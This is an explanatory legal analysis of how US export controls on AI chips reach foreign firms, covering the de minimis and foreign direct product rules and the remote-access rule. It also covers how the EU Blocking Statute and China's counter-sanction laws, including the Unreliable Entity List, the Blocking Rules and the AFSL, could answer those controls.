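# Blocking statutes and counter-sanction laws against US AI chip export controls

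## How US chip controls reach foreign firms, and how other states can answer

Blocking statutes and counter-sanction laws are two ways for a state to resist another state's economic restrictions. A blocking statute forbids those it covers from complying with specified foreign measures, and usually denies those measures effect in local courts. A counter-sanction law lets a state penalise those who make, carry out or assist foreign measures against it. Both respond to extraterritorial measures, which are rules a state applies to conduct, persons or goods outside its territory. The European Union has had a blocking statute since 1996, and China has built a set of such laws since 2020. US export controls on AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, apply extraterritorially on a large scale. Since 2022 they have come to cover factories in Taiwan, data centres in Malaysia and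 the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, sells Chinese companies computing power from Nvidia chips housed in data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the US Commerce Department opened an investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal probe into whether chips went on to China illegally. US law would still apply at several points to a similar operator that had smuggled nothing, had no American owners or premises, used chips made in Taiwan and kept its servers in Malaysia.

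### Jurisdiction that travels with the chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main US export control rules for chips. Since 2022 BIS has restricted what Americans anywhere may do to help advanced chip production in China, but the rules on goods matter more for the operator. An item "subject to the EAR" stays subject to them no matter who owns it or how often it changes hands. If one Asian company ships a server from Singapore to another Asian company in Malaysia, the EAR treat that as a re-export. If the server changes hands within Malaysia, that is an in-country transfer. Either can need a US licence, just as the first shipment out of California would.

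Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, every item of US origin is subject to the EAR wherever it is. So is a foreign-made product if controlled US content makes up more than a *de minimis* share of its value. The threshold is 25 per cent for most destinations, including China, and 10 per cent for a few embargoed countries such as Iran. US parts or software count as controlled if they would themselves need a licence for that destination. A $100,000 server built in Malaysia with $30,000 of controlled US components is therefore subject to the EAR when shipped to Shanghai. With $20,000 of such components it normally would not be, although for some products any amount of controlled US content is enough.

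This test alone would miss a great many AI chips, because a chip fabricated in Taiwan may contain no American parts. The foreign direct product rule fills the gap by looking at how the manufacturer made the chip. The version for advanced computing, set out in BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, covers AI chips and the computers that contain them, and a Taiwanese chip can fall under it by either of two routes:

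- The chip is the direct product of listed technology or software that is itself subject to the EAR, for example certain chip-design software.
- The chip comes from a plant where the whole plant, or any "major component" of it, is the direct product of listed US-origin technology or software.

Under the second route, a major component is any equipment essential to production, and BIS includes testing equipment in that definition. One essential machine built to an American design is enough for a chip to qualify, even if the machine's maker assembled it outside the United States. Advanced foundries depend on such machines, so in practice the route covers nearly every leading AI chip.

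The rule also has a destination test. In late 2024, the seller had to know that the chip was going to one of a listed set of countries, or to a company anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or in "Country Group D:5". That group covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. In January 2025 BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, a Biden-era plan for licensing AI chips worldwide, extended the test to any destination. BIS never enforced the plan's new licensing requirements and has now rescinded the plan, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the foreign direct product rule keeps its worldwide scope. A chip that leaves Taiwan for Malaysia is therefore under US jurisdiction from the start. Whether it needs a licence depends on the type of chip, the destination, the use and the customer.

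### The customer and the chip's history

The Entity List is BIS's list of foreign parties to whom items subject to the EAR may not be supplied without a licence. For some listed firms BIS adds a "footnote 4", which applies a further version of the foreign direct product rule. BIS's summary table, *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024), gives the range of goods under the main footnotes as "any item", so the product need not be an AI chip. The rule applies if the product was made with the specified US technology or tools and the seller knows that the listed firm is a party to the deal or will get the product inside something it has ordered. In October 2023 BIS applied footnote 4 to two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Foundries need a licence before they can send those firms finished chips made to the firms' own designs,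 as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains.

General Prohibition 10 of the EAR bars anyone from dealing in an item while knowing that it was or will be involved in an export control violation. The BIS text lists the forbidden dealings, which include buying, storing, using, selling, transporting, financing and servicing. A related BIS provision, *Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported or reexported*, specifies that "no person" includes a non-US third party. So if a broker smuggles servers into Malaysia, the operator who knowingly switches them on breaks US law, and so do the bank that finances the purchase and the contractor who repairs the cooling, if they also know. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so deliberately ignoring signs of a violation is a poor defence.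 The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) states that no licence exceptions, the EAR's standing exemptions, apply to this prohibition. BIS relied on the same prohibition in May 2025 when it warned companies about using Huawei's Ascend chips.

### From the destination to the headquarters, and then to remote use

The first AI chip controls, in October 2022, depended mostly on a chip's destination, so a Chinese company could buy chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. From 17 November 2023, BIS required a licence for advanced chips going to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau, wherever the company was located. The AI Diffusion Rule then moved this requirement into its own worldwide licensing scheme. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, many buyers thought the headquarters requirement had lapsed too. Asia Times reported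 that Chinese firms hurried to fill data centres in Singapore and Malaysia with Nvidia hardware, and cited industry estimates that hundreds of thousands of restricted chips may have reached Chinese-owned subsidiaries this way.

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, rejected that reading. The requirement dated from 2023, before the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS held that it had never stopped applying. The guidance still let bona fide data-centre operators use and service the chips they already had "until further notice".

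None of this applied to an operator that owned its chips and only rented them out. BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and repeated the advice in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese AI developer barred from buying a cluster in Malaysia could therefore still rent one there to train a model.

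BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that opening considerably. BIS filed the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on publication three days later. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. BIS still licenses the supply of chips rather than the cloud service. A supplier needs a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world when it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau.

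"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), a measure that multiplies a chip's operating speed by the bit length of its operations. An Nvidia H200 has a TPP of a little under 16,000, so the threshold is around 760 of them, a small cluster by current AI training standards. An operator cannot easily stay below the threshold by spreading customers over several sites, because the count, according to Morrison Foerster, runs across "linked data centres" that share resources and workloads as one system. The *de minimis* allowance does not apply. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

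The rule also applies to chips an operator already has. If it bought them for local customers and later starts serving Chinese ones above the threshold, the change of use needs a licence. Operators that were already above the threshold before publication have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will review applications case by case. Morrison Foerster call several of BIS's statements about the legal status of these earlier arrangements contestable, understandably, since BIS had itself advised that cloud services fell outside the EAR.

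A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. An operator there needs the licence even if it has never served a Chinese company, but an American cloud provider building in the same country does not need one if the supplier meets certain reporting requirements. BIS also warns that it will consider import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the export control system for countries that tolerate evasion.

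### What may go to China under licence

The United States has loosened its rules somewhat for buyers in China while tightening them for Chinese companies abroad. Since 15 January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has let exporters seek case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both fall under these limits. Licence applications for more powerful chips still face a presumption of denial.

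The conditions are heavy. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay American orders or take foundry capacity away from them. Total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to US customers. An independent American laboratory must test the chips in the United States. The buyer must screen its remote users, and the applicant must provide a list of remote users with ties to China and seven other places.

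This policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. The presumption of denial still applies to re-exports, so a chip made in Taiwan has to pass through the United States first to qualify. It also still applies to Chinese-headquartered companies elsewhere, so a Chinese company has a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than for the same chips at its Malaysian subsidiary.

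### Export controls and sanctions

Chip controls work differently from financial sanctions, though the two are often lumped together. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control runs most US financial sanctions, which apply to persons and money. The Treasury names a company, freezes its assets in the United States and forbids Americans to deal with it. These rules reach foreigners mostly through payments, because a dollar transfer usually passes through an American bank.

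Lawyers call this kind of prohibition a primary sanction. It binds US persons and covers transactions with some US connection. Secondary sanctions target foreigners whose dealings have no such connection. For example, a Turkish bank that handles an Iranian payment in euros may have broken no US prohibition, but the US government can still threaten to cut it off from the American banking system.

Chip controls are formally closer to primary sanctions. An operator that re-exports a chip without the required licence violates US law, and the US government can fine or prosecute it. In Kuala Lumpur, the controls probably feel more like secondary sanctions, since the only American connection may be a machine in a Taiwanese factory. The November 2026 rule makes the distinction even less clear. BIS threatens operators with the loss of future supplies, and foreign persons involved in evasion with a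 place on the Entity List. Secondary sanctions work through the same kind of exclusion. The classification matters because a blocking statute drafted against particular sanctions may not cover an export licence.

### Three answers open to other states

A government that objects to these controls can pass a blocking statute, which forbids compliance with them. If the operator's home state had one that named the EAR, the operator would commit an offence at home by refusing a Chinese customer because BIS required it, but would still commit an offence in the United States by serving that customer without a licence. A blocking statute binds only those under the enacting state's jurisdiction, and it works only if they fear that state at least as much as losing American chips.

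A state can instead use a counter-sanction law to penalise firms that comply with US controls. The pressure may then come from the customer's state rather than the operator's own. Suppose the operator cuts off a Chinese AI company to keep its chip supply. The Chinese authorities could restrict the operator's business in China, or the customer could sue it for damages in a Chinese court. The effect depends on how much the operator has to lose in China. Blocking statutes and counter-sanction laws overlap in practice, and a state can combine them in one statute.

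The remaining answer is for a state to restrict its own exports in return. A state that dominates the supply of something American industry needs, as China does with many rare earths, can require export licences for it and then withhold them. The data-centre operator may never notice, because nobody has ordered it to disobey BIS and it can go on complying with US law.

Blocking statutes and counter-sanction laws put pressure on firms, so they can change US policy only indirectly, by making compliance so costly that companies stop complying or lobby Washington for relief. Meanwhile, the companies bear the cost. Export restrictions instead limit the other country's supplies, and the two governments can bargain over them directly. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) paused a rule extending Entity List restrictions to listed firms' affiliates, as part of a truce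 in which China suspended new controls on rare earths.

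## The EU Blocking Statute and why it does not cover chip controls

### The pipeline dispute of 1982

European governments resisted US export controls in 1982, fourteen years before the EU had a blocking statute. The dispute concerned a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. In December 1981, after Poland's communist government declared martial law, the Reagan administration stopped American companies from exporting oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 it extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that made equipment using licensed American technology, much as the foreign direct product rule now does for chips.

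European manufacturers had already signed contracts for turbines and compressors, and their governments wanted them to deliver. Britain used the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which European Sanctions' *United States* still lists as the British blocking statute. The Act lets a minister forbid people who do business in Britain from complying with foreign trade measures that threaten British interests. The trade secretary issued an order against the US re-export controls at the end of June, and in August directed four companies, including the turbine maker John Brown Engineering, not to comply with them. The French government went further with Dresser France, whose Texan parent had told it to stop work. On 23 August it requisitioned the company, forcing it to hand over its compressors.

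Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of a Houston company, sold 2,400 strings of geophones (ground sensors used in oil and gas exploration) to Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles for use in the Soviet Union, then refused to deliver them, citing the US embargo. In September 1982 the president of the District Court in The Hague ordered delivery, with a penalty for each day of delay. He did not need a blocking statute to do so. He accepted that a Dutch court may give effect to a foreign state's mandatory rules if the contract is closely enough connected with that state, but he found no ground in international law for US jurisdiction over a Dutch company's exports to the Soviet Union.

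The US Commerce Department responded with temporary denial orders, which cut the named companies off from American goods and technology. It issued the first orders against Dresser France and the French contractor Creusot-Loire as soon as the first compressors had left port, then added John Brown and firms in Italy and West Germany. On 13 November President Reagan lifted the pipeline controls and announced an understanding with the allies on trade with the Soviet bloc, though France said it had not agreed to anything.

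The British and French orders got equipment to the Soviet Union that an American parent company had tried to hold back. It is much less clear that they caused Reagan's withdrawal. Italian and West German firms also shipped, without comparable government orders, and the Dutch judgment rested on ordinary private law. American manufacturers were complaining about lost sales, and the administration needed its allies for other things. Those allies were also united, because they all wanted the gas.

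### What Regulation 2271/96 requires

In 1996 the US Congress passed laws that penalised foreign companies for certain business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The Council of the EU replied that November with a blocking statute, *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96* (1996). It applies to companies incorporated in the EU, to EU nationals resident there, and to most other people who live or work there. It therefore covers an American company's Dutch subsidiary but not, according to guidance the European Commission issued in 2018, its Dutch branch, because a branch has no legal personality of its own.

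The main provisions all refer to the foreign laws in the regulation's annex:

- Under Article 2, anyone whose economic or financial interests those laws affect must tell the Commission within 30 days. In a company, the duty falls on directors and managers.
- Article 4 denies recognition and enforcement in the EU to foreign judgments and administrative decisions that give effect to the listed laws.
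- Article 5 forbids compliance, "actively or by deliberate omission", including compliance through a subsidiary. The Commission can authorise a company to comply if refusing would seriously damage the company's interests or the EU's.
- Article 6 lets those covered recover damages from whoever caused their loss by applying the listed laws. A court can order the seizure and sale of that person's assets in the EU.
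- Article 9 leaves penalties to the member states, which must make them "effective, proportional and dissuasive". In Germany the maximum fine is €500,000.

Article 6 makes most sense against the Cuban measures. One of the 1996 laws lets Americans sue foreign companies that use property the Cuban government expropriated from them. A Spanish hotel company that lost such a case in Florida could sue the winner in Spain and recover the money from the winner's European assets. If a US government agency caused the loss, state immunity would probably defeat the claim.

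National practice varies considerably. Al-Haq's *Defending Justice* (2025), a legal brief from a Palestinian human rights organisation that wants the EU to use the statute more, describes limited implementation and diverging approaches among member states. In one of the better-known cases, the Austrian bank BAWAG closed the accounts of about a hundred Cuban customers in 2007 because an American fund was about to buy it. Austria opened proceedings, the bank obtained a US licence to keep the customers, and Austria dropped the case. The statute worked about as well as its drafters could have hoped, but the sums were small and the US had little reason to refuse the licence.

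### Proving why a company left

Under the Commission's guidance, EU companies may enter or leave the Iranian and Cuban markets as they see fit. A company breaks Article 5 only if it leaves because of the listed US laws. Violations are therefore difficult to detect when companies don't disclose their reasons.

The EU Court of Justice dealt with this problem in *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* in December 2021. Telekom supplied telephone and internet services to the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, which the Iranian state owns. In November 2018 the United States put the bank back on its sanctions list, and within days Telekom terminated the contracts. It also terminated its contracts with other customers that had Iranian links. The Telekom group made about half its turnover in the United States.

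The Court held that Article 5 applies even when no US authority has ordered a company to act. The company may still end a contract without giving reasons if national law allows it. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that it acted to comply with a listed law, the company must prove that it had another reason. If it can't, a court can annul the termination, provided that this does not harm the company out of proportion to the statute's aims. The court should also consider whether the company had asked the Commission for authorisation when weighing that harm.

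This helps customers considerably with evidence, since they rarely have access to a supplier's internal discussions. It also means that the companies with the most American business, which US pressure affects most, have the best argument for an exception.

In *IFIC Holding v Commission* (July 2023), the EU's General Court reviewed the Commission's decision to let a company comply with US sanctions. IFIC, a German company indirectly owned by the Iranian state, held shares in other German companies. After the United States sanctioned IFIC in 2018, the securities depository Clearstream withheld its dividends. The Commission authorised Clearstream to comply with the US measures for a year and later renewed the authorisation. IFIC argued that the Commission should have heard it first and considered its losses. The Court rejected both arguments and held that the Commission could focus on the damage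 to Clearstream and the EU without weighing it against the damage to IFIC. A foreign customer may therefore lose the statute's protection without being heard.

### What European companies did in Iran

The statute had its largest test after May 2018, when the United States left the Iran nuclear deal and announced that it would restore sanctions. The EU added the restored sanctions to the statute's annex by 7 August, the day the first of them took effect. According to the European Commission's *What is the blocking statute?*, the update was meant to sustain legitimate trade with Iran.

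Most large companies left anyway. Total, the French oil company, held just over half of a project worth nearly $5 billion in Iran's South Pars gas field. It said in May that it would withdraw unless Washington gave it a waiver, noting that American banks took part in more than 90 per cent of its financing. It got no waiver and withdrew. Maersk, Daimler and Siemens stopped or wound down their Iranian business. Swift, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, suspended several Iranian banks that November. Trade in goods between the EU and Iran fell from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019. France, Germany and Britain set up a payment channel, INSTEX, which completed one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023.

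Few companies used the statute's procedures. In 2021 the Commission reported several dozen notifications since August 2018, and fewer requests for authorisation. Those numbers are low for such a large withdrawal from Iran, which suggests that many companies preferred to leave quietly and call it a commercial decision. The statute did not keep European business in Iran, though it may have slowed some departures or improved the terms on which customers lost their contracts.

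The Commission said in January 2021 that it would consider amending the statute to better deter extraterritorial sanctions and reduce compliance costs. It held a public consultation that autumn, but no amendment has followed.

### A Dutch toolmaker and a Chinese fab

ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips. Suppose BIS orders it to stop servicing machines at a Chinese chip factory, or fab. ASML is incorporated in the EU, so the statute applies to it, and the order would be extraterritorial in the sense the EU objects to. But Article 5 would not stop ASML from obeying, because it bans compliance only with the laws listed in the annex, which do not include the chip controls.

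The statute's annex lists six US acts and two sets of US regulations, all concerning Cuba or Iran. It does not list the EAR or the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its authority over the EAR. ASML would therefore have no duty to notify the Commission and would need no authorisation to comply with the controls. The special rule on burden of proof from *Bank Melli* would not help the Chinese customer either.

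The statute can cover export controls. Its annex already lists the Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations, which restrict the re-export to Iran of goods that came from the United States. The annex also describes an exception for US goods that make up less than 10 per cent of a foreign product's value, which closely resembles the EAR's *de minimis* rule. The EU could add a chip control to the annex without changing the statute's main text.

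For now the fab would have to rely on its contract, as Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles did in 1982. EU rules on contracts let a court give effect to the mandatory rules of the country where the contract is performed. Servicing takes place in China, so US law would not qualify on that ground, though a court could still take the US order into account as a fact. But the contract itself may well excuse the supplier when export controls prevent performance.

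### Whether to add the EAR

The Commission can add a law to the annex by a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers the EU's legislators have given it. To qualify, the law must apply extraterritorially and harm the interests of both the EU and people or companies exercising rights under the EU treaties. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have two months to object, and either can extend this period by four months.

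The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, has strengthened the case for using this power. According to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026), the bill would give the Netherlands, Japan and other allies 150 days to align their rules on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China with US rules. If an ally missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to extend US controls to that country's tools. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue last year. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

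If the annex included the EAR, ASML could tell the US government that European law forbade it to comply, as John Brown could in 1982. The threat of such a conflict might also make Congress more cautious. The Commission could list only the EAR provisions that override Dutch export policy, since the annex already names individual sections of one US act.

A narrow listing would be important, because the EU supports much of what the EAR do. They also restrict exports to Russia, where the EU and the United States have coordinated their controls since 2022. On China, the two disagree largely about who decides on controls. dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026) reports that when the EU warned Washington on 30 November, it also said it shares the American security aim.

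The Netherlands also has its own controls. ASML has never shipped its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, to China. Since September 2023 the Dutch government has required licences for the more capable of ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and a year later it extended the requirement to two more models that the United States had until then controlled directly. If the Dutch government refuses a licence, ASML cannot export the machine, even if a blocking statute forbids it to comply with US law. Such a statute could help only where US controls go further than Dutch ones. The MATCH Act would widen that gap by covering more DUV tools and tightening the rules on servicing machines already in China.

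The greatest difficulty is ASML's dependence on American technology. Its San Diego subsidiary, Cymer, makes light sources for its machines. If ASML defied BIS and lost access to American parts, it could no longer build machines for anyone. If the EU listed the EAR, ASML would therefore apply for authorisation to comply with them. It would probably get it, because the Commission's criteria include the loss of essential inputs that a company cannot reasonably replace. Listing the EAR would give ASML some time to bargain and more paperwork, but could end with the Commission allowing Europe's most important chip company to obey them.

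### Protest, and a different instrument

Dutch and EU leaders have mostly lobbied and protested. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) reported in June that cabinet members were in Washington for the second time in a short period to discuss the bill. In November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has also argued that controls between allies should be "agreed not imposed", as the headline of The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML’s China business* (2026) puts it. The Dutch parliament has written to US lawmakers, and The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the prime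 minister, Rob Jetten, is seeking European support.

The EU is also debating whether to use the Blocking Statute to protect the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which the United States sanctioned on 9 October 2026. Reboul (2026) argues in *The Clock Is Ticking* that the Commission should activate the statute promptly. The EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called that a last resort in November, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating as Kallas Calls Blocking Statute* (2026). On 4 December the justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, still gave no clear answer, as Anadolu Ajansı's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor* reports. One of the temporary US exemptions for dealings with the court expires on 7 April 2027. If the Commission hesitates this long over a court that the EU strongly supports, it is unlikely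 to move faster over export controls whose aim it partly shares.

The Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, would suit the MATCH Act better. It applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change its policy. The Commission investigates, the Council decides by qualified majority whether there is coercion, and the EU then tries to negotiate. If negotiation fails, the EU can respond with tariffs, export restrictions or limits on access to public contracts, services and investment.

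A 150-day deadline for the Netherlands to change its export rules comes close to that definition. The existing EAR fit it less well because their main target is China's access to chips, and Washington would say the same of the MATCH Act. The instrument would at least spare ASML contradictory orders, since it targets the other country's trade and leaves the company free to comply. But the EU would have to risk a wider trade conflict with the United States over one company's sales to China.

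## China's laws against complying with foreign restrictions

The EU Blocking Statute applies only to the foreign laws listed in its annex. China's laws have no such annex, so they could apply to US chip controls without amendment. Under most of them, a ministry must first act against a particular foreign measure or firm, but one lets a Chinese company go straight to court.

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issued the first two instruments, the Unreliable Entity List in September 2020 and the Blocking Rules in January 2021. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (AFSL) followed in June 2021 and ranks above both. The State Council, China's cabinet, added regulations implementing the AFSL in March 2025, then Decree 834 on supply-chain security and Decree 835 on foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction in April 2026.

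| Instrument | Whom it binds or penalises | Official step needed first | Exemption | Right to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable Entity List | Foreign firms and individuals | A listing decision | Only for Chinese parties that need to trade with a listed firm | No |
| Blocking Rules | Chinese parties, including foreign firms' Chinese subsidiaries | A prohibition order | Chinese parties only | Yes, including against foreign firms |
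| AFSL, Article 12 | Any organisation or individual | None | None | Yes |
| Decree 834, Article 15 | Foreign firms and individuals | An investigation and a decision | None stated | No |
| Decree 835 | Any organisation or individual (reach abroad disputed) | A finding by the Ministry of Justice | Chinese parties only | Yes |

Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) warns that a company that drops a Chinese supplier to comply with US export controls could face action under several of these laws at once.

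### The Unreliable Entity List

MOFCOM's *Provisions on the Unreliable Entity List* (2020) let the government penalise a foreign firm that endangers China's sovereignty, security or development interests. The government can also penalise a foreign firm that cuts off or discriminates against a Chinese party, if doing so violates "normal market transaction principles" and causes serious damage. The provisions do not order anyone to disobey a foreign law.

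A committee of government departments decides which firms to list. It can investigate first and let the firm defend itself, or list the firm directly if it considers the facts clear. Penalties include bans on trading with or investing in China, entry bans, loss of work permits, and fines of unspecified size. The committee may give a firm time to change its conduct before the penalties take effect.

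The provisions do not specify whether a supplier that obeys BIS violates normal market principles. The supplier would argue that companies ordinarily obey export laws, and MOFCOM could reply that a foreign government's order is not a commercial reason. MOFCOM's treatment of PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, suggests that it would take the stricter view. US law presumes that goods from Xinjiang involve forced labour and bars their import. According to Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security* (2026), MOFCOM began investigating PVH in September 2024 over alleged discrimination against Xinjiang products and listed it in February 2025.

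MOFCOM made its first listings in February 2023. Morgan Lewis counts three listings in 2024 and 67 in 2025. Most of the firms on the list work in defence, but on 9 October 2025 MOFCOM added TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to find out how they work and who made them. In 2023 TechInsights found that the Chinese foundry SMIC had made the processor in a new Huawei phone using a 7-nanometre process, which many people took as evidence that US controls were failing. In 2024 it found parts made by Taiwan's TSMC in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip. According to Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, that discovery led to a US Commerce Department investigation.

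The listing bars TechInsights from trade with China and new investment there. It also forbids Chinese organisations and individuals to do business with the company or give it data. TechInsights had not cut off any Chinese customer, but its work helps the US government detect export-control violations. MOFCOM's action against it is therefore fairly weak evidence of the risk to a supplier that only complies with BIS rules.

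### The Blocking Rules and the third-country test

MOFCOM's *Rules on Counteracting Unjustified Extra-territorial Application of Foreign Legislation and Other Measures* (2021) are the closest Chinese equivalent of the EU statute. Chinese parties must report to MOFCOM within 30 days if a foreign measure restricts their normal business with a third country. A committee led by MOFCOM then considers whether the measure violates international law and how it affects China. If the committee finds the measure unjustified, it can have MOFCOM issue a prohibition order, which forbids recognising, enforcing or complying with the measure. Under the rules, companies may comply with a foreign measure unless MOFCOM has issued such an order.

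A Chinese party can apply for an exemption, much as an EU company can ask the Commission for authorisation. MOFCOM must decide within 30 days of accepting the application. If a Chinese party disobeys an order or fails to report, MOFCOM can warn it, order it to correct its conduct and fine it. The government may support a Chinese party that suffers heavy losses from obeying an order, which the EU statute does not provide for.

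Anyone who complies with a blocked measure and harms a Chinese party can be sued for damages, but only Chinese parties can apply for the exemption that would protect against such a suit. A Malaysian data-centre operator could therefore lose a lawsuit in China over conduct for which its own Chinese subsidiary might have obtained permission.

Article 2 limits MOFCOM's blocking rules to foreign measures that restrict Chinese parties' business with "a third State (or region)" or its companies. The rules fit poorly if BIS stops Nvidia from shipping chips from California to Shanghai, because no third country is involved. If BIS stops a Malaysian company from selling the same chips to a Chinese one, it interferes in trade between China and Malaysia, which is much closer to what the rules describe. MOFCOM would be unlikely to accept the argument that BIS has restricted only the Malaysian seller,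 since a ban on selling also stops the Chinese company from buying. The words "or region" probably also let MOFCOM apply the rules to trade with Taiwan.

MOFCOM first used the rules on 2 May 2026, more than five years after issuing them. The US Treasury had sanctioned five Chinese oil refineries, including Hengli Petrochemical's refinery in Dalian, for allegedly buying Iranian crude. MOFCOM ordered that nobody recognise, enforce or comply with those sanctions. The case easily met the third-country test because the United States was penalising Chinese companies for trading with Iran.

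The order bars banks and suppliers in China from freezing the refineries' assets or stopping dealings with them merely to satisfy the Treasury. It may also prevent a party from relying on a sanctions clause to excuse not performing a contract, according to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons in CTILS's *China Continues to Develop its Anti-sanctions Toolkit and Put Them into Action* (2026).

The order covers only the Iran-related sanctions on five named companies. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) cites media reports that President Trump, after a state visit to China later in May, said he was considering lifting the sanctions. The order may have contributed, but a state visit gives a president other reasons to consider lifting sanctions. MOFCOM could issue a similarly narrow order against chip controls, perhaps covering the headquarters test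 or the Entity List entries of a few Chinese firms.

### The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and discrimination

Article 12 of the AFSL is the broadest of these provisions for a company that follows US chip controls. It forbids any organisation or individual from carrying out, or helping to carry out, discriminatory restrictive measures that a foreign state has adopted against Chinese citizens or organisations (National People's Congress Standing Committee, *中华人民共和国反外国制裁法*, 2021, official Chinese text). An injured Chinese party can ask a court to stop the conduct and award damages, and several companies have sued.

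Article 12 applies without a prior order, so a supplier cannot rely on MOFCOM's announcements to avoid breaching it. Nor can the supplier apply for an exemption. The State Council's 2025 implementing regulations, *实施《中华人民共和国反外国制裁法》的规定*, let parties request permission in special circumstances, but only to deal with someone China itself has penalised, not to comply with a foreign measure.

Article 12 has no third-country test, so a ban on sales from California to Shanghai could qualify as easily as one on sales from Malaysia, provided that it discriminates against Chinese parties. The headquarters test looks vulnerable to a claim of discrimination. If a Malaysian-owned company and a Chinese-owned one want the same chips for neighbouring buildings in Johor, BIS treats them differently because of where their parent companies are based. An Entity List entry goes further by naming a specific company.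 The US government would answer that it distinguishes by security risk, and that the headquarters test covers every country under a US arms embargo. A licensing requirement that applied equally to all buyers would be harder to call discriminatory.

Defendants could also argue from the law's history. When officials presented the draft in April 2021, their explanation concerned sanctions over Taiwan, Hong Kong, Tibet, Xinjiang, maritime disputes and the pandemic, and did not mention technology. The draft covered foreign measures adopted "for the purpose of" interfering in China's internal affairs. Legislators removed the purpose requirement, but Article 3 of the final law still refers to interference alongside discrimination. A chip supplier could argue that Article 12 covers only the measures Article 3 describes, and that refusing to sell a processor does not interfere in China's internal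 affairs.

Conflict of Laws' *China Enacts the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* notes that Article 3 does not specify whether all its conditions must hold at once, and concludes from the law's broad purpose that they may not have to. The 2025 regulations also weaken the supplier's argument by treating harm to China's "sovereignty, security, or development interests" the same as interference, at least when the government imposes penalties. *From Legislation to Action* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) connects this change with US export controls, which it considers harmful to China's development interests but not typical interference. But the regulations' article on lawsuits largely repeats Article 12, so courts still have to decide how far it extends.

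Apart from lawsuits, the government can put anyone who directly or indirectly helps make or carry out a discriminatory measure on a countermeasures list. It can deny them visas, freeze their assets and forbid people in China to do business with them. It can extend these penalties to a listed company's senior managers and a listed person's spouse. The 2025 regulations specify that the assets include patents, shares and unpaid invoices, so a chip supplier can have substantial assets at risk in China even if it owns no factory there. The regulations also let officials summon a company that complies with a foreign measure and order it to stop. Yin and colleagues read this power as covering foreign firms as well as Chinese ones.

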